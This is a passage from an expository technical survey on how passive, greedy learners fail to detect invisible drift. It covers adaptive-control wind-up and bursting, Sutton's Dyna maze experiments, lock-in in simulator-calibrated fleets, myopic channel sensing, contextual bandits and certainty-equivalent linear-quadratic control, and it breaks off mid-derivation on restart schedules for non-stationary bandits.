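In one of their examples, the output depends on the current and previous inputs through two unknown coefficients. The input is a mix of three sine waves for 2,500 steps and then stays at 1. From that point, the output reveals only the sum of the coefficients. If the estimator discounts old data, here by 10 percent a step, its information about the individual coefficients decays to nothing. But they also prove that without noise, the prediction error goes to zero whether or not the input is persistently exciting, so an engineer who checked only the forecasts would not notice the loss.

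Engineers call the resulting growth in uncertainty wind-up. *A New Exponential Forgetting Algorithm for Recursive Least-Squares Parameter Estimation* (Shin and Lee, 2020) and *SIFt-RLS* (2024) both treat it as a known weakness of exponential forgetting, which shrinks each observation's weight by a constant factor every step. The estimator discounts its old information about every parameter but gains new information only about those that the current inputs reveal. At a discount of 1 percent a step, the variance of an unobserved parameter doubles about every 69 steps, whereas in a Kalman filter it grows only linearly.

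In practice, an estimator with a very large variance overreacts to noise. Evestedt, Medvedev and Wigren (2005), in *Windup Properties of Recursive Parameter Estimation Algorithms in Acoustic Echo Cancellation*, studied systems that stop a microphone from sending a loudspeaker's sound back to the person at the other end of the line. Such a system has to estimate how the room echoes, and it learns nothing about this while the loudspeaker is silent. In their simulation, the room never changed, but the Kalman filter's estimate of the echo got worse as the music from the loudspeaker gradually faded.

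Stenlund and Gustafsson solve this by letting the variance grow only for the combinations of parameters that the current input gives information about. In the simulations of Evestedt and colleagues, this method performed best on the fading music. Goel and colleagues also restrict forgetting to the directions in which new information is arriving. Stenlund and Gustafsson acknowledge that their filter takes longer to track a change that happens while the input is uninformative. They suggest adding a detector that temporarily raises the variance when forecasts start to fail. This can speed up tracking, but only for changes that affect the forecasts.

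These fixes suit an estimator whose inputs come from elsewhere, like the music. But when a learner chooses its own inputs, preventing wind-up also stops the gain from rising near the uninformative estimate, and that rise would have freed the learner by accident.

### Bursting

In some feedback loops, a wrong estimate eventually produces the data that correct it. Engineers call this bursting. The controlled system runs quietly for a long time while the estimate drifts, then suddenly behaves erratically before settling down again. Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, includes bursting among the failures that engineers had to explain before anyone could trust adaptive control. The main early paper is Anderson's *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985). Espana and Praly (1993) credit it with tracing the bursts,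 in loops with random disturbances, to reference signals that aren't persistently exciting.

Åström's *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control* gives an example in which a controller tries to hold an output at 1. Each period, the output equals an unknown factor times its previous value, plus the control, plus a constant disturbance that the controller's model leaves out. As long as the output stays at 1, a disturbance of 0.9 has the same effect as an extra 0.9 in the unknown factor, so the controller's estimate of the factor settles 0.9 too high. Nothing seems wrong, because the output is on target.

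But the controller now overcorrects. Any deviation from the target is followed in the next period by one with the opposite sign and 0.9 times the size. With these settings, deviations die out if the disturbance is below about 0.95. Above that they grow, and the output swings widely. The disturbance is small compared with the swings, so the data now give a much clearer measure of the unknown factor and the estimate improves. The output then settles, and the estimate begins to go wrong again.

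The unknown factor never changes in this example, so bursting doesn't require drift. Weak excitation isn't the only cause either, since Åström also gets bursts from a simple system with randomly varying coefficients.

Drift makes bursts harder to rule out. Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, describes an estimator without excitation as "blind" to some movements of the parameters, and shows how large the resulting error can be. Suppose θ always lies between 0 and 5 and moves by at most 0.001 a period. Informative inputs first let the estimator learn that θ is 0. The input then drops to zero for 5,000 periods, during which θ drifts to 5 and the estimate stays at 0. When the input returns, the forecast is off by five times the size of the input. The sequence can then repeat in the other direction, and keep alternating forever.

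If θ drifted ten times more slowly, a quiet spell ten times as long would lead to an equally large error. Tsakalis proves this for a wide class of estimators. This is a worst case, in which the inputs happen to vanish exactly when θ moves, but Tsakalis points out that a designer often has little control over the inputs once an estimator is part of a feedback loop.

A burst corrects the estimate only if the error disturbs something the learner observes. In Åström's loop it does, because a bad enough estimate makes the output unstable. But the error doesn't affect the average response that Keskin and Zeevi's stuck learner observes. Its control is 0, so the average response is 0, as the learner predicts, whatever θ is.

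The remedy in Anderson's 1985 paper is to feed the system input signals with a rich mix of frequencies, which amounts to deliberate exploration. If the signals never stop, the system spends effort on them even when its estimates are good. *Active Sensing Subserves Task-Level Control* (Lamperski, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) describes an intermittent variant based on animals, which alternate between moving to sense their surroundings and moving to complete a task. The controller adds exploratory movements when its uncertainty rises above an upper threshold and stops them when its uncertainty falls below a lower one. In simulations with well-chosen thresholds, this gave lower tracking errors than constant exploration and took less control effort.

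## Which changes never appear in the data a passive learner collects?

A commuter who always takes the fastest route they know will soon notice if it closes, but may never find out if a faster road opens somewhere else. In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton tested both kinds of change on learners in a small simulated maze. A learner earned a reward of 1 each time it reached the goal, then went back to the start. A step into a wall left it where it was.

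All the learners used Dyna, a design that builds a model of the world from experience and plans with it. For every real step, they practiced ten imagined steps in the model. One version, Dyna-Q−, always made the move with the highest estimated value, so it learned passively.

In the first experiment, a short route was open for 1,000 steps. Sutton then blocked it and opened a longer one. Dyna-Q− reliably found the new route after about 800 steps. Its old route now ended at a wall, and each failed attempt lowered the value of that move until another move had a higher value.

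In the second experiment, only a long route was open for 3,000 steps. Then a shortcut opened, and the long route stayed as it was. Dyna-Q− never found the shortcut. Every step on the long route still led where the agent's model predicted, so no prediction error led it to explore elsewhere.

A learner can also fail to adapt when its data does show a change. After the short route closed, the usual moves of Dyna-AHC, an older version of Dyna, no longer got it to the goal. Despite this evidence, it earned almost no reward after the closure.

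### A bonus for long-untried actions

A third version, Dyna-Q+, did find the shortcut. When it updates the value of a move, it adds a bonus of ε√n to the reward, where n is the number of steps since it last actually made that move from that position and ε is a small constant. The bonus is 10ε after 100 steps and 100ε after 10,000. Planning also raises the values of earlier moves that lead to the neglected one, so the learner may travel several steps out of its way to retry it.

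The square root fits a model in which values drift as a random walk, because the standard deviation of a belief about an action left untried for n weeks eventually grows like √n. Suppose product B looks 4 a week worse than product A, and the shop adds 0.5√n to its estimate for a product that has been off display for n weeks. The shop would then retry B about every 64 weeks and lose an average of about 0.06 a week if B is still that much worse.

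Dyna-Q+ learned the long route fastest, but its checks slightly lowered its rate of reward over the first 3,000 steps. Sutton notes that it would eventually do worse than Dyna-Q− in a world that never changed, and suggests adjusting ε to how variable the environment is.

### Two worlds with the same record

A better updating rule would not have helped Dyna-Q−. If two mazes are identical except that one has the shortcut, a learner that hasn't yet stepped into the gap has seen the same things in both. It therefore makes the same next move in both, and unless that move is into the gap, the outcome is the same too. Its records of the two mazes stay identical for as long as it avoids the gap.

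Parikh and colleagues prove a general version of this that allows for random outcomes. If two worlds differ only in the outcomes of actions the learner never takes, the learner's records have the same probability distribution in both, so no updating rule or alarm can distinguish them. An alarm that goes off by mistake in 5 percent of unchanged worlds also goes off in only 5 percent of worlds changed in this way, so it misses 95 percent of these changes. Collecting the same kind of data for longer makes no difference.

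A shop that uses a mean-reverting drift model may still return to a neglected product, but until then it would act the same whether or not the product had improved.

### A fleet that runs on an old simulator

Parikh and colleagues study this problem for an operator with many similar units, such as stores or vending machines. In each period, the operator sees each unit's state (such as its stock), chooses an action (such as an order), and then sees the profit. Profit also depends on something the operator doesn't record, such as whether local demand is high or low.

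The operator has a simulator that gives the average profit of every action in every state. The paper assumes these averages were exactly right for the historical period. Since then, the mix of high-demand and low-demand units may have drifted, but the profit from a given order at a given level of demand has not changed.

The paper's first theorem shows that if the mix hasn't drifted, no strategy can earn more on average than the policy that is best in the simulator. Unlike a seller who doesn't yet know the demand curve, the operator starts with the best policy, so exploration can raise average earnings only after the mix has drifted.

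A passive operator keeps the simulator up to date with on-policy data. The simplest method gives each action in each state its own estimate, a weighted average of the simulator's original value and the profits observed since. In the paper's simulations, the original value has the same weight as 25 observations. Suppose the original values are 10 for action A and 8 for action B, and A has averaged 12 over 100 new observations. The new estimate for A is (25 × 10 + 100 × 12)/125, or 11.6. B has no new observations, so its estimate stays at 8 after this and every later update.

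Parikh and colleagues call this lock-in. An operator who always picks the action with the highest estimate will never try B if A's original value and all of A's observed profits exceed B's original value. Lock-in comes from estimating each action separately, so a model that links the actions might avoid it, but only by ruling out some of the worlds that fit the record.

The paper calls a hidden drift visible if on-policy data determine the new best action, and invisible if they don't. The shortcut is invisible to Dyna-Q−. The blocked route is a less obvious case because the learner could tell that its old route had failed, but hitting the wall didn't show where the new route was. It found the new route only because the old one had lost enough value for other moves to look better.

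### How large the loss can get

The second theorem in Parikh and colleagues shows how much a learner can lose when it can't see a drift. Their construction has one unit, one state and no noise. For example, product A might always earn a shop 12 a week, while product B would earn 8 at first and 0.1 more for each week the shop displays A. After 40 weeks of displaying A, the two are equal, and from then on B is better.

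The shop displays A and earns exactly 12, as its simulator predicted. Its estimate for B stays at 8, so it displays A again. It would get the same numbers however often it refit its simulator.

Now suppose the shop stays open for N weeks and switches to B after s of them. From then on it earns 0.1(s − 40) more each week, for N − s weeks, so its total gain is

0.1 × (s − 40) × (N − s).

The two factors in brackets add up to N − 40, so their product is largest when they are equal. The best time to switch is therefore halfway between week 40 and the end. Switching at that point gains 0.1 × ((N − 40)/2)², and a passive shop gets none of this gain.

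| Weeks open | Best time to switch to B | B's weekly profit after the switch | Total loss from staying with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | after 70 weeks | 15 | 90 |
| 200 | after 120 weeks | 20 | 640 |
| 400 | after 220 weeks | 30 | 3,240 |

The general formula has B's rate of improvement, D, in place of 0.1 and the time at which the products become equal in place of 40. The loss grows with the square of the time remaining after that point. It is measured against the best schedule the shop could have fixed in advance if it had known how B would change.

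Oddly, the learner's own repeated action causes the drift in this construction. B improves only while the shop displays A, perhaps because customers get keener on a product they haven't seen for a while, so the best schedule waits until long after week 40 to switch. A shop that switched at week 41 would be left with an advantage of only 0.1 a week.

A passive shop's loss would still grow with the square of the remaining time if B improved by 0.1 every week whatever the shop did. The best plan would then be to switch as soon as B overtook A, and a passive shop would lose 177 over 100 weeks instead of 90.

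The total loss keeps growing quadratically only if B keeps improving. If B leveled off at 15, the shop would never lose more than 3 a week, and in the long run its total loss would grow only in proportion to time. The same is true whenever profits have a fixed upper limit. Parikh and colleagues get quadratic growth over any horizon by letting the maximum profit rise with its length.

### When only some units take an action

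Data on an action that only some of a fleet's units take can be misleading. In their third theorem, Parikh and colleagues prove that the record reveals an action's average profit in a given state if a schedule fixed in advance sometimes assigns that action there. The record can't reveal the average if no unit ever takes the action in that state. If a rule chooses actions based on past results, the raw average may be biased.

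Suppose a large order would earn an average of 10 at half the stores and 4 at the other half, so the overall average is 7. The stores have the same stock today, but past sales suggest which group each store belongs to. The operator gives the first group a large order 90 percent of the time and the second group 10 percent of the time. Most large orders then go to the first group, so their raw average profit is 9.4. To correct this, the operator can divide the profit from each large order by that store's probability of getting one, add up the results, and divide by the total number of stores. This gives the second group its proper weight and brings the average back to 7.

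A passive operator can't make this correction. It always places large orders at the first group of stores and never at the second, so its raw average is 10 and it has no results from the second group to reweight. If a large order at the second group later became worth 12, the average would still be 10.

### How shared structure can reveal untried actions

Suppose a maze has a sliding door that opens one passage whenever it closes another. A learner that knew this could work out that one passage was open by hitting the closed one. Parikh and colleagues show in their fourth theorem when this kind of inference works for a fleet.

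Suppose each store is either quiet or busy, and an order earns the following:

| | Quiet store | Busy store |
|---|---|---|
| Small order | 10 | 14 |
| Large order | 4 | 24 |

When the operator calibrated the simulator, 25 percent of stores were busy. Small orders earned an average profit of 11 and large ones 9, so the operator now places only small orders. Later, the average profit on small orders rises to 12.4. If a share p of stores is busy, that average is 10 + 4p, so p must now be 60 percent. Large orders earn 4 at a quiet store and 24 at a busy one, so they would now average 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 24, or 16. The operator can therefore work out that it should switch to large orders, even though it has placed none since the drift began.

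This inference fails if small orders sell out everywhere, because they then earn the same at quiet and busy stores, and their average earnings contain no information about p. The baker who sells all 50 loaves whether demand is 60 or 200 has this problem.

Noise also limits how much the operator can learn from small orders. Suppose profits on small orders have a standard deviation of about 4 across stores. With 400 observations, the average has a standard error of 0.2, which means an error of about 5 percentage points in p and about 1 in the estimate for large orders. If small orders earned 10 at quiet stores and 10.4 at busy ones, the operator would need 40,000 observations to get equally precise estimates.

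With more types of store, the operator needs more kinds of data. Each action that the policy takes in some state gives a row of numbers, which are the action's profits at the different types of store. The requirement that the shares of the types sum to 1 adds a row of ones. The on-policy data always determine the full mix if the rank of these rows equals the number of types. The rank is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a combination of the others. In the two-type example, the rows are (10, 14) and (1, 1), so the rank is 2 and the condition holds. With sold-out stores, the first row would be (10, 10), which is ten times the second, so the rank would be 1 and the condition would fail.

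Here is a case with three types where the condition fails:

| | Quiet store | Normal store | Busy store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small order | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Large order | 2 | 10 | 20 |

Originally, 20 percent of stores were quiet, 60 percent were normal and 20 percent were busy. Small orders averaged 10.8 and large ones 10.4, so the operator placed small ones. Then two thirds of the normal stores became busy. Large orders would now average 14.4, but small orders still average 10.8 because they sell out at both normal and busy stores. The operator can work out from that average only that 20 percent of stores are quiet. Depending on how many of the others are busy, large orders could average anywhere from 8.4 to 16.4.

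When several mixes fit the data, the fitting method in Parikh and colleagues picks the one closest to the original. In this example, the original mix still fits, so the method keeps it, and the operator continues to place small orders and loses 3.6 per store. A model with shared structure can therefore lock in too, but only on questions that its data leave open.

Data on a second order size could solve the problem. Suppose the policy places medium orders at stores with empty shelves, and these earn 5, 12 and 16 at the three types of store. Their average would have risen from 11.4 to 13, and the learner could work out the new mix of stores from this average and the one for small orders.

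A learner can sometimes find the best order size even when the rank condition fails. If the average for small orders fell below 8, more than two thirds of stores would have to be quiet, and small orders would be best however the other stores were divided. In Parikh and colleagues' simulated vending machines, the data likewise sometimes fit several mixes that all lead to the same orders.

### What the learner has to know already

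The theorem requires a good deal of prior knowledge:

- The operator must know how many types of store there are and what every action earns at each type, including actions that the policy never takes.
- Those profits must not have changed. Only the mix of types may drift.
- The mix must be the same at every stock level.
- One store's orders must not affect another store's results, as they might if the two served the same customers.

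The condition on stock is hard to meet. Stores with empty shelves are more likely to be busy, so the results of medium orders there would come disproportionately from busy stores. In the simulated fleet of Parikh and colleagues, a machine's stock also carries some information about local demand. They acknowledge that their assumption of exact calibration therefore holds only approximately.

Not knowing the profits of untried actions is a more basic difficulty. In the simulations, these figures follow from the rules of the simulated world. A real operator would have to get them from theory or from a time when stores did place large orders, and an old average isn't enough. In the two-type example, large orders averaged a profit of 9 when 25 percent of stores were busy. That average fits profits of 4 at quiet stores and 24 at busy ones, but also profits of 8 and 12. Data from small orders can't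 show which pair is right, because the pairs differ only in the profits from large orders, which no store now places.

Suppose 60 percent of stores are busy. If the operator wrongly believes that large orders earn 4 at quiet stores and 24 at busy ones, it will switch to large orders, expecting to earn 16. It will actually earn 10.4 and discover the mistake. If it wrongly believes the figures are 8 and 12, it will expect large orders to earn only 10.4 and stay with small ones, which earn 12.4. Its forecasts for small orders will keep coming true, so it will not discover that large orders would have earned 16.

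## When is passive updating good enough?

Passive updating works well when the learner gets data on the actions it didn't take without exploring. In the simplest case, the learner sees the outcome of every action, whichever one it takes. Suppose the baker who sells out every day starts writing down each customer who leaves without bread. If 80 people want a loaf, sales plus the customers written down add up to 80, whether the shop baked 50 loaves or 100.

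If every action gives the same information and none of them changes the environment, even a forward-looking learner has no reason to explore, and the greedy choice is best even when demand drifts. The baker still needs a reasonable drift model, but larger trial orders wouldn't help build one because they would add nothing to the notes.

For rewards that never change, the decoy test of Slivkins and colleagues leads to the same conclusion. They extended it to learners that see more than their own rewards. In that version, a decoy is a model that ranks a wrong action first and matches the truth in everything the learner observes while taking that action. No such model exists if the learner observes the outcomes of all actions.

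Passive updating can still get full feedback when the options' outcomes are linked. For example, if two stalls always split the same 100 customers, someone who spends a day at one can work out how many customers the other had.

### Channels that recover while nobody uses them

In each period, a radio user picks one of several channels to transmit on, sees whether it is good or bad, and earns 1 or 0 accordingly. The channels keep changing whether or not anyone uses them, which makes this a restless bandit. Finding the best policy for restless bandits is computationally intractable in general, but the greedy rule is often optimal when the channels are identical.

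Let p11 be the chance that a good channel is still good in the next period, and p01 the chance that a bad one has become good. If w is the user's probability that an unobserved channel is good, then its probability for the next period is

w′ = w × p11 + (1 − w) × p01.

With p11 at 0.9 and p01 at 0.2, the user's beliefs change as follows:

| Periods since the user saw the channel | Belief if it was good | Belief if it was bad |
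|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.781 | 0.438 |
| 4 | 0.747 | 0.507 |
| 10 | 0.676 | 0.648 |
| Long run | 0.667 | 0.667 |

A greedy user stays on a channel after a good result, because its belief for that channel is then 0.9 and no other channel's can be higher. After a bad result the belief is 0.2, the lowest possible value, so the user switches. The user leaves a channel only after a bad result, so its belief for each channel it has left rises over time and is highest for the one it left longest ago. If it last saw three channels bad one, two and three periods ago, it tries the one it saw three periods ago, for which its belief is 0.438. The user therefore cycles through the channels in a fixed order.

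This user never tries a channel just to gain information, yet it keeps returning to the ones it has left. While it is away, its drift model raises its belief that those channels are good, and its belief in the current channel drops sharply as soon as that channel turns bad. The user doesn't need to know the two probabilities, only that p11 is larger. Zhao, Krishnamachari and Liu (2007), in *On Myopic Sensing for Multi-Channel Opportunistic Access*, point out that the rule therefore adapts automatically if the probabilities change, provided p11 stays larger.

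The greedy rule is provably optimal for two channels. *Optimality of Myopic Sensing in Multichannel Opportunistic Access* (Ahmad, Liu and colleagues, 2008) extends this result to any number of channels when p11 is at least as large as p01, meaning that a channel's successive states are positively correlated.

In their proof, Ahmad and colleagues compare the immediate gain from choosing the likelier channel with what the user might lose later. If the beliefs for two channels are x and y, with x larger, choosing the first gains x − y now. Choosing the second might leave the user better placed afterward, so they need a limit on that advantage. They get it by comparing two users who go around the same circle of channels, one a step ahead of the other, each moving on after a bad result. If the one behind catches up, they earn the same from then on, and the one ahead can never earn more than one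 unit more in total. The later advantage of choosing the second channel is therefore worth at most x − y, the immediate gain from choosing the first.

If p11 is smaller than p01, a channel is more likely to be good after a bad period than after a good one. The greedy user then stays after a bad result and leaves after a good one. Ahmad and colleagues proved that this strategy is optimal for two or three channels, or for any number if the user values each period's reward at no more than half the previous period's. They also gave a counterexample with four channels and no discounting. According to Zhao and colleagues, the known failures occur when p01 exceeds p11 by almost 1, and the losses are very small.

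With the probabilities in the table, a user who always stays on one channel earns 0.667 a period. Zhao and colleagues' formula gives 0.822 for a greedy user with two channels and 0.870 for one with unlimited channels. Someone who always knew the state of both channels in advance would earn 0.889. So the greedy policy, though optimal for two channels, has a dynamic regret of about 0.067 a period, which never falls to zero.

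### What the proofs assume

These proofs assume that the channels are identical and independent, and that the user checks one per period without error.

If the user sometimes mistakes a good channel for a bad one, a bad result is weaker evidence that the channel is bad. Zhao and Krishnamachari (2008), in *Structure and Optimality of the Myopic Policy in Opportunistic Access*, proved that the greedy rule is still optimal for two channels if such false alarms are rare enough. With the same probabilities, the limit is about 2.8 percent. At that rate, a failure lowers the user's belief that a channel is good from 0.9 to 0.34, the lowest belief an unobserved channel can have, so switching is at least as good as staying. At a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, the belief would fall only to 0.53, and the user might do better to stay.

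The greedy rule can also fail when a user checks more channels than they can use, because a second good channel adds no reward but still provides information, which the rule ignores. *On the Optimality of Myopic Sensing in Multi-channel Opportunistic Access* (2011) studies users who check several channels at once and gives two counterexamples to the rule's optimality. *Sufficient Conditions on the Optimality of Myopic Sensing in Opportunistic Channel Access* (2013) finds a condition under which the rule stays optimal. For a user who checks two positively correlated channels and uses one, almost all transition probabilities with p11 below 0.5 satisfy this condition.

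Channels with more than two quality levels also need extra conditions. Ouyang and Teneketzis (2013), in *On The Optimality of Myopic Sensing in Multi-State Channels*, require that a better state now makes a better state more likely in the next period. They also require the states' rewards to differ enough for the immediate gain from choosing the best-looking channel to outweigh any later loss. Wang (2016), in *Optimality of Myopic Policy for Restless Multiarmed Bandit with Imperfect Observation*, gives similar conditions for noisy observations.

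Finally, the user must know which of p11 and p01 is larger. *The Non-Bayesian Restless Multi-Armed Bandit* (Dai, Gai and colleagues, 2011) drops this assumption by treating the two greedy rules, staying after good results and staying after bad ones, as the arms of an ordinary bandit. Its algorithm tries both rules for stretches that slowly get longer, and increasingly favors the one that earns more. With two or three channels, the algorithm's total loss compared with a user who knows the probabilities grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of time. But it explores deliberately to find out which drift model is right.

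### The safe-action trap

Suppose the user can also rent a private line that always yields 0.7, slightly more than the channels' long-run average of 0.667. A greedy user stays on a good channel, since 0.9 is more than 0.7. When the channel turns bad, the user's belief about it drops to 0.2. The user has either left the other channels after bad results or not tried them yet, so the user's belief about each is at most 0.667. The user therefore switches to the private line.

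The user never leaves the private line, because its beliefs about the channels rise toward 0.667 while it is there and so never reach 0.7. If there are two channels, ignoring the private line and cycling greedily between the channels would earn 0.822 a period, so the trapped user loses at least 0.12 a period.

The remedy is to check a channel before it looks like the better choice. The calculation is simplest with one channel and the private line. After a bad result, suppose the user spends k periods on the private line and then tries the channel, which is good with probability w. A good spell lasts ten periods on average, and the user needs one more period to see that it has ended. The average reward per period is therefore

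(0.7k + 10w) / (k + 1 + 10w).

| Periods on the private line before each check | Chance that the channel is good | Average reward per period |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.759 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.783 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.791 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.772 |
| Never checks | – | 0.700 |

The best plan is to check after four periods. The channel's expected payoff is then only 0.55, so checking sacrifices about 0.15, but a good result leads to about ten periods with a payoff of 1. A greedy user never accepts that initial loss.

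Beliefs about neglected actions have to recover enough to exceed, at some point, the expected reward of the action in use. This always happens with identical channels, because a bad result lowers the belief about the current channel below the beliefs about all the others. It may not happen when channels differ, even if none of them is perfectly safe. Suppose one channel is good 75 percent of the time after a good period and 68 percent of the time after a bad one. The belief that it is good never falls below 0.68, so a greedy user who settles on it never returns to the channels whose beliefs recover only to 0.667.

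Whittle's index is a standard way to include the value of information in such a comparison. Liu and Zhao (2008), in *Indexability of Restless Bandit Problems and Optimality of Whittle's Index*, explain it as the subsidy for leaving a channel alone that would make a forward-looking user indifferent between using the channel and taking the payment. In the example above, the private line acts as a subsidy of 0.7. Since the best plan is to check the channel when the belief about it is 0.55, the channel's index at that belief must be above 0.7.

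Liu and Zhao proved that for identical channels, the index gives the same ranking as the user's beliefs, so a greedy user makes the same choices as one who follows the index. But the user learns nothing from a safe action, so its index is just its reward. A greedy user compares that reward only with the channel's expected reward and ignores what they would learn by visiting the channel.

### When varied cases do the exploring

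A learner may also try different actions because it faces different cases. In a contextual bandit, the learner sees some information about each case, called the context, before it chooses. For example, a doctor might see a patient's records before choosing between two treatments. If each treatment looks best for some patients, even a doctor who always picks the one that looks best will keep using both.

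Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, work out when this is enough. In their main model, treatment i gives a patient with context X an average benefit of X·βᵢ, where the vector βᵢ is unknown and fixed. With two treatments, the greedy rule splits the patients along a boundary through the origin and assigns one treatment to each side. The paper's condition, covariate diversity, requires that the contexts on either side of any such boundary vary in every direction. Formally, for every vector u, the smallest eigenvalue of

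E[XXᵀ × 1{X·u ≥ 0}]

must be at least some fixed positive number. Both treatments then keep getting informative patients, however wrong the current estimates are. Bastani and colleagues prove that the greedy rule's regret grows only logarithmically if there are also not too many patients close to the true boundary. No algorithm can achieve a slower rate in general.

For example, let the context be a single number z between −1 and 1, and let each treatment's benefit be z times an unknown slope. A greedy doctor gives the treatment with the higher estimated slope to patients with positive z and the other to patients with negative z, and so never stops using either treatment.

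Covariate diversity is a stricter condition than it may sound, because it fails if the model includes a constant term. Suppose treatment A has a benefit of 10 + z and treatment B has a benefit of 9 + 3z, so B is better for patients with z above 0.5. After a few unlucky cases, the doctor estimates B's benefit as 7 + 2z. B now looks worse than A for every patient, by at least 2, so the doctor never uses it again. Covariate diversity rules out this case because the context here is the pair (1, z), whose first entry never varies.

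Greedy learning can also stop choosing one of three treatments. If the estimated slopes are 1, 2 and 3, the middle treatment looks best only for a patient with z exactly 0. With more than two treatments, or without covariate diversity, Bastani and colleagues prove only that greedy learning has some chance of success.

They therefore propose Greedy-First, an algorithm that starts greedy, tests whether each arm is getting sufficiently varied cases, and explores only if the test fails. Bastani and colleagues also cite an empirical study by Bietti and colleagues (2018), in which greedy learning beat a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400 of 524 public datasets. So natural variation may often be enough, but Greedy-First is safer for someone who can't tell in advance.

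A little random variation in the contexts can be enough for greedy learning to succeed. Kannan and colleagues (2018) show this in a setting where an adversary picks the contexts and a small amount of random noise is then added to them. Slivkins and colleagues give the resulting regret bound as roughly √T/σ, where T is the number of rounds and σ is the size of the noise, so reducing the noise to a tenth makes the bound ten times as large.

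Slivkins and colleagues reach a similar result with their decoy test. They consider linear models with a finite set of possible contexts, in which all arms share unknown parameters. If each arm's context varies independently of the others' and in every direction, there are no decoys and greedy learning succeeds. But if one arm's reward depends on a parameter that affects no other arm, a learner that underrates this parameter may never use that arm, and so never correct the mistake.

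Variation helps only if the model lets the learner generalize from one case to another. Slivkins and colleagues also study models that assume only that similar cases have similar rewards. Almost every such problem has a decoy, even with varied contexts, because the learner can infer little about one kind of case from data on very different ones. They also find decoys in almost all linear and polynomial bandits without contexts. Their proof guarantees only that the chance of a decoy trapping the learner is above zero, and that chance could be very small.

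All of these proofs assume that the rewards stay fixed. The two-treatment result of Bastani and colleagues looks the easiest to extend to drifting rewards, because covariate diversity depends on the contexts and not on the treatments' effects. Both treatments would keep getting informative patients as their effects changed, much as persistent excitation requires. A greedy doctor who gave less weight to old cases would probably keep up with slow drift, although regret could no longer grow as slowly as the logarithm of time. The decoy test is less reassuring, because a problem that has no decoy today may have one after the rewards change.

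Drift might even help. Bastani and colleagues cite pricing studies in which changes in demand help a greedy seller explore. They note that pricing is easier in one respect, because the seller learns something about the same demand curve from every price, whereas a doctor gets no data on a treatment they don't use. But drift isn't guaranteed to help even in pricing-type problems. Keskin and Zeevi describe learners that stayed stuck while the parameter cycled.

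### Steering a linear system

Certainty equivalence has a good record in linear-quadratic control, where a controller keeps a linear system near a target and pays for squared deviations and squared effort. In the simplest version, the deviation x changes according to

next x = ax + bu + noise,

where u is the control, and each period costs x² + u². If the controller knows a and b, the best policy is to set u to −kx for some fixed k. A certainty-equivalent controller calculates k from its estimates of a and b.

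Small errors in these estimates do little harm. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) proves that once the estimation error is small enough, the extra control cost is proportional to the square of the error, so halving the error cuts the extra cost to about a quarter.

But this only helps a controller that already has good estimates. Faradonbeh, Tewari and Michailidis (2018), in *On Adaptive Linear-Quadratic Regulators*, explain how certainty equivalence can preserve bad estimates. Suppose a is 0.69 and b is 0.5, but the controller believes that both are 1. It then chooses k = 0.62 and expects 1 − 0.62, or 38 percent, of each deviation to remain in the next period. The true share is 0.69 − 0.5 × 0.62, which is also 38 percent. Because its forecasts are right, it keeps its estimates. The best k is actually 0.38, so the controller's average cost is about 6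 percent higher than necessary.

With a constant k, the controller can learn only a − bk from the data, not a and b separately. Exactly self-confirming estimates form a set of zero volume, so a small random change almost surely moves the estimates out of that set. Faradonbeh and colleagues' algorithm updates its estimates at ever longer intervals and adds a random error to them each time. These errors shrink roughly like n^(−1/4), where n is the number of periods so far.

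The added errors increase regret only slightly, for the same reason that estimation errors do. Faradonbeh and colleagues prove that regret is essentially proportional to the sum of the squared differences between the controls used and the best ones. An error of size n^(−1/4) therefore adds about n^(−1/2) to regret in each period, or about √n over n periods. They prove this rate for the algorithm, up to a logarithmic factor. They get a similar rate for Thompson sampling and conjecture that in general no method can do better.

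If a controller has the right prior knowledge, its regret can grow only logarithmically. In the example, a controller that knew *b* could calculate *a* from the 38 percent.

Both papers assume that the system never changes. If it does change, whether certainty equivalence still works depends on what is drifting. Suppose a and b are known and fixed, but a drifting disturbance also affects x, such as a draft in a heated room. The controller can subtract the known effects of x and u from each new reading, leaving the disturbance plus noise. Its actions don't affect how much it learns about the disturbance, so it has no reason to explore.

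Drift in a and b is harder to handle. Suppose the controller has found the best k, 0.38, for a = 0.69 and b = 0.5, so half of each deviation remains in the next period. Then b doubles to 1 and a rises to 0.88. The share that remains is still half (0.88 − 0.38 = 0.5), so the data look the same as before, although the best k is now 0.52. Only a change in k can reveal this invisible drift.

The two changes would cancel exactly only by coincidence. If only a or only b had changed, the remaining share would have changed too, and the controller would have detected it. It would still have had to vary k to tell which one had changed.

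A controller can't track this kind of drift using random errors that shrink to zero, because they don't provide persistent excitation. It would have to keep the errors from shrinking to zero, and so accept slightly worse control in every period.

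## How much exploration does a given amount of change require?

A learner whose own data can't reveal every change that matters has to keep testing other actions for as long as the drift continues. How often it should test depends on how much the rewards can change. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, measure this with a variation budget V, an upper limit on the total change in mean rewards over the horizon. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the total is the sum of the largest change in any arm's mean at each step.

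An arm whose expected reward rises from 0.4 to 0.75 uses 0.35 of the budget, whether it jumps in one step or rises gradually over a thousand. An arm whose expected reward rises by 0.1 and falls back fifty times uses 10. The theory is about how much a learner loses under the worst pattern of change that the budget allows, so it doesn't require a model of how the rewards drift.

### Restarting on a schedule

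One way to cope with drift is to run a standard bandit algorithm for B steps, discard everything it has learned and start again. This has two drawbacks.

The first is relearning. With K arms, a good algorithm earns about √(KB) less than the best single arm over a block of B steps. A horizon of T steps contains T/B blocks, so the total loss from relearning is about T√(K/B).

The second cost comes from drift within a block. If the means move by v during a block, the best single arm for that block is never more than 2v worse than the best arm of the moment. That costs at most 2vB per block and 2VB over all blocks. Leaving out the factor of 2, the total is about

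T√(K/B) + VB.

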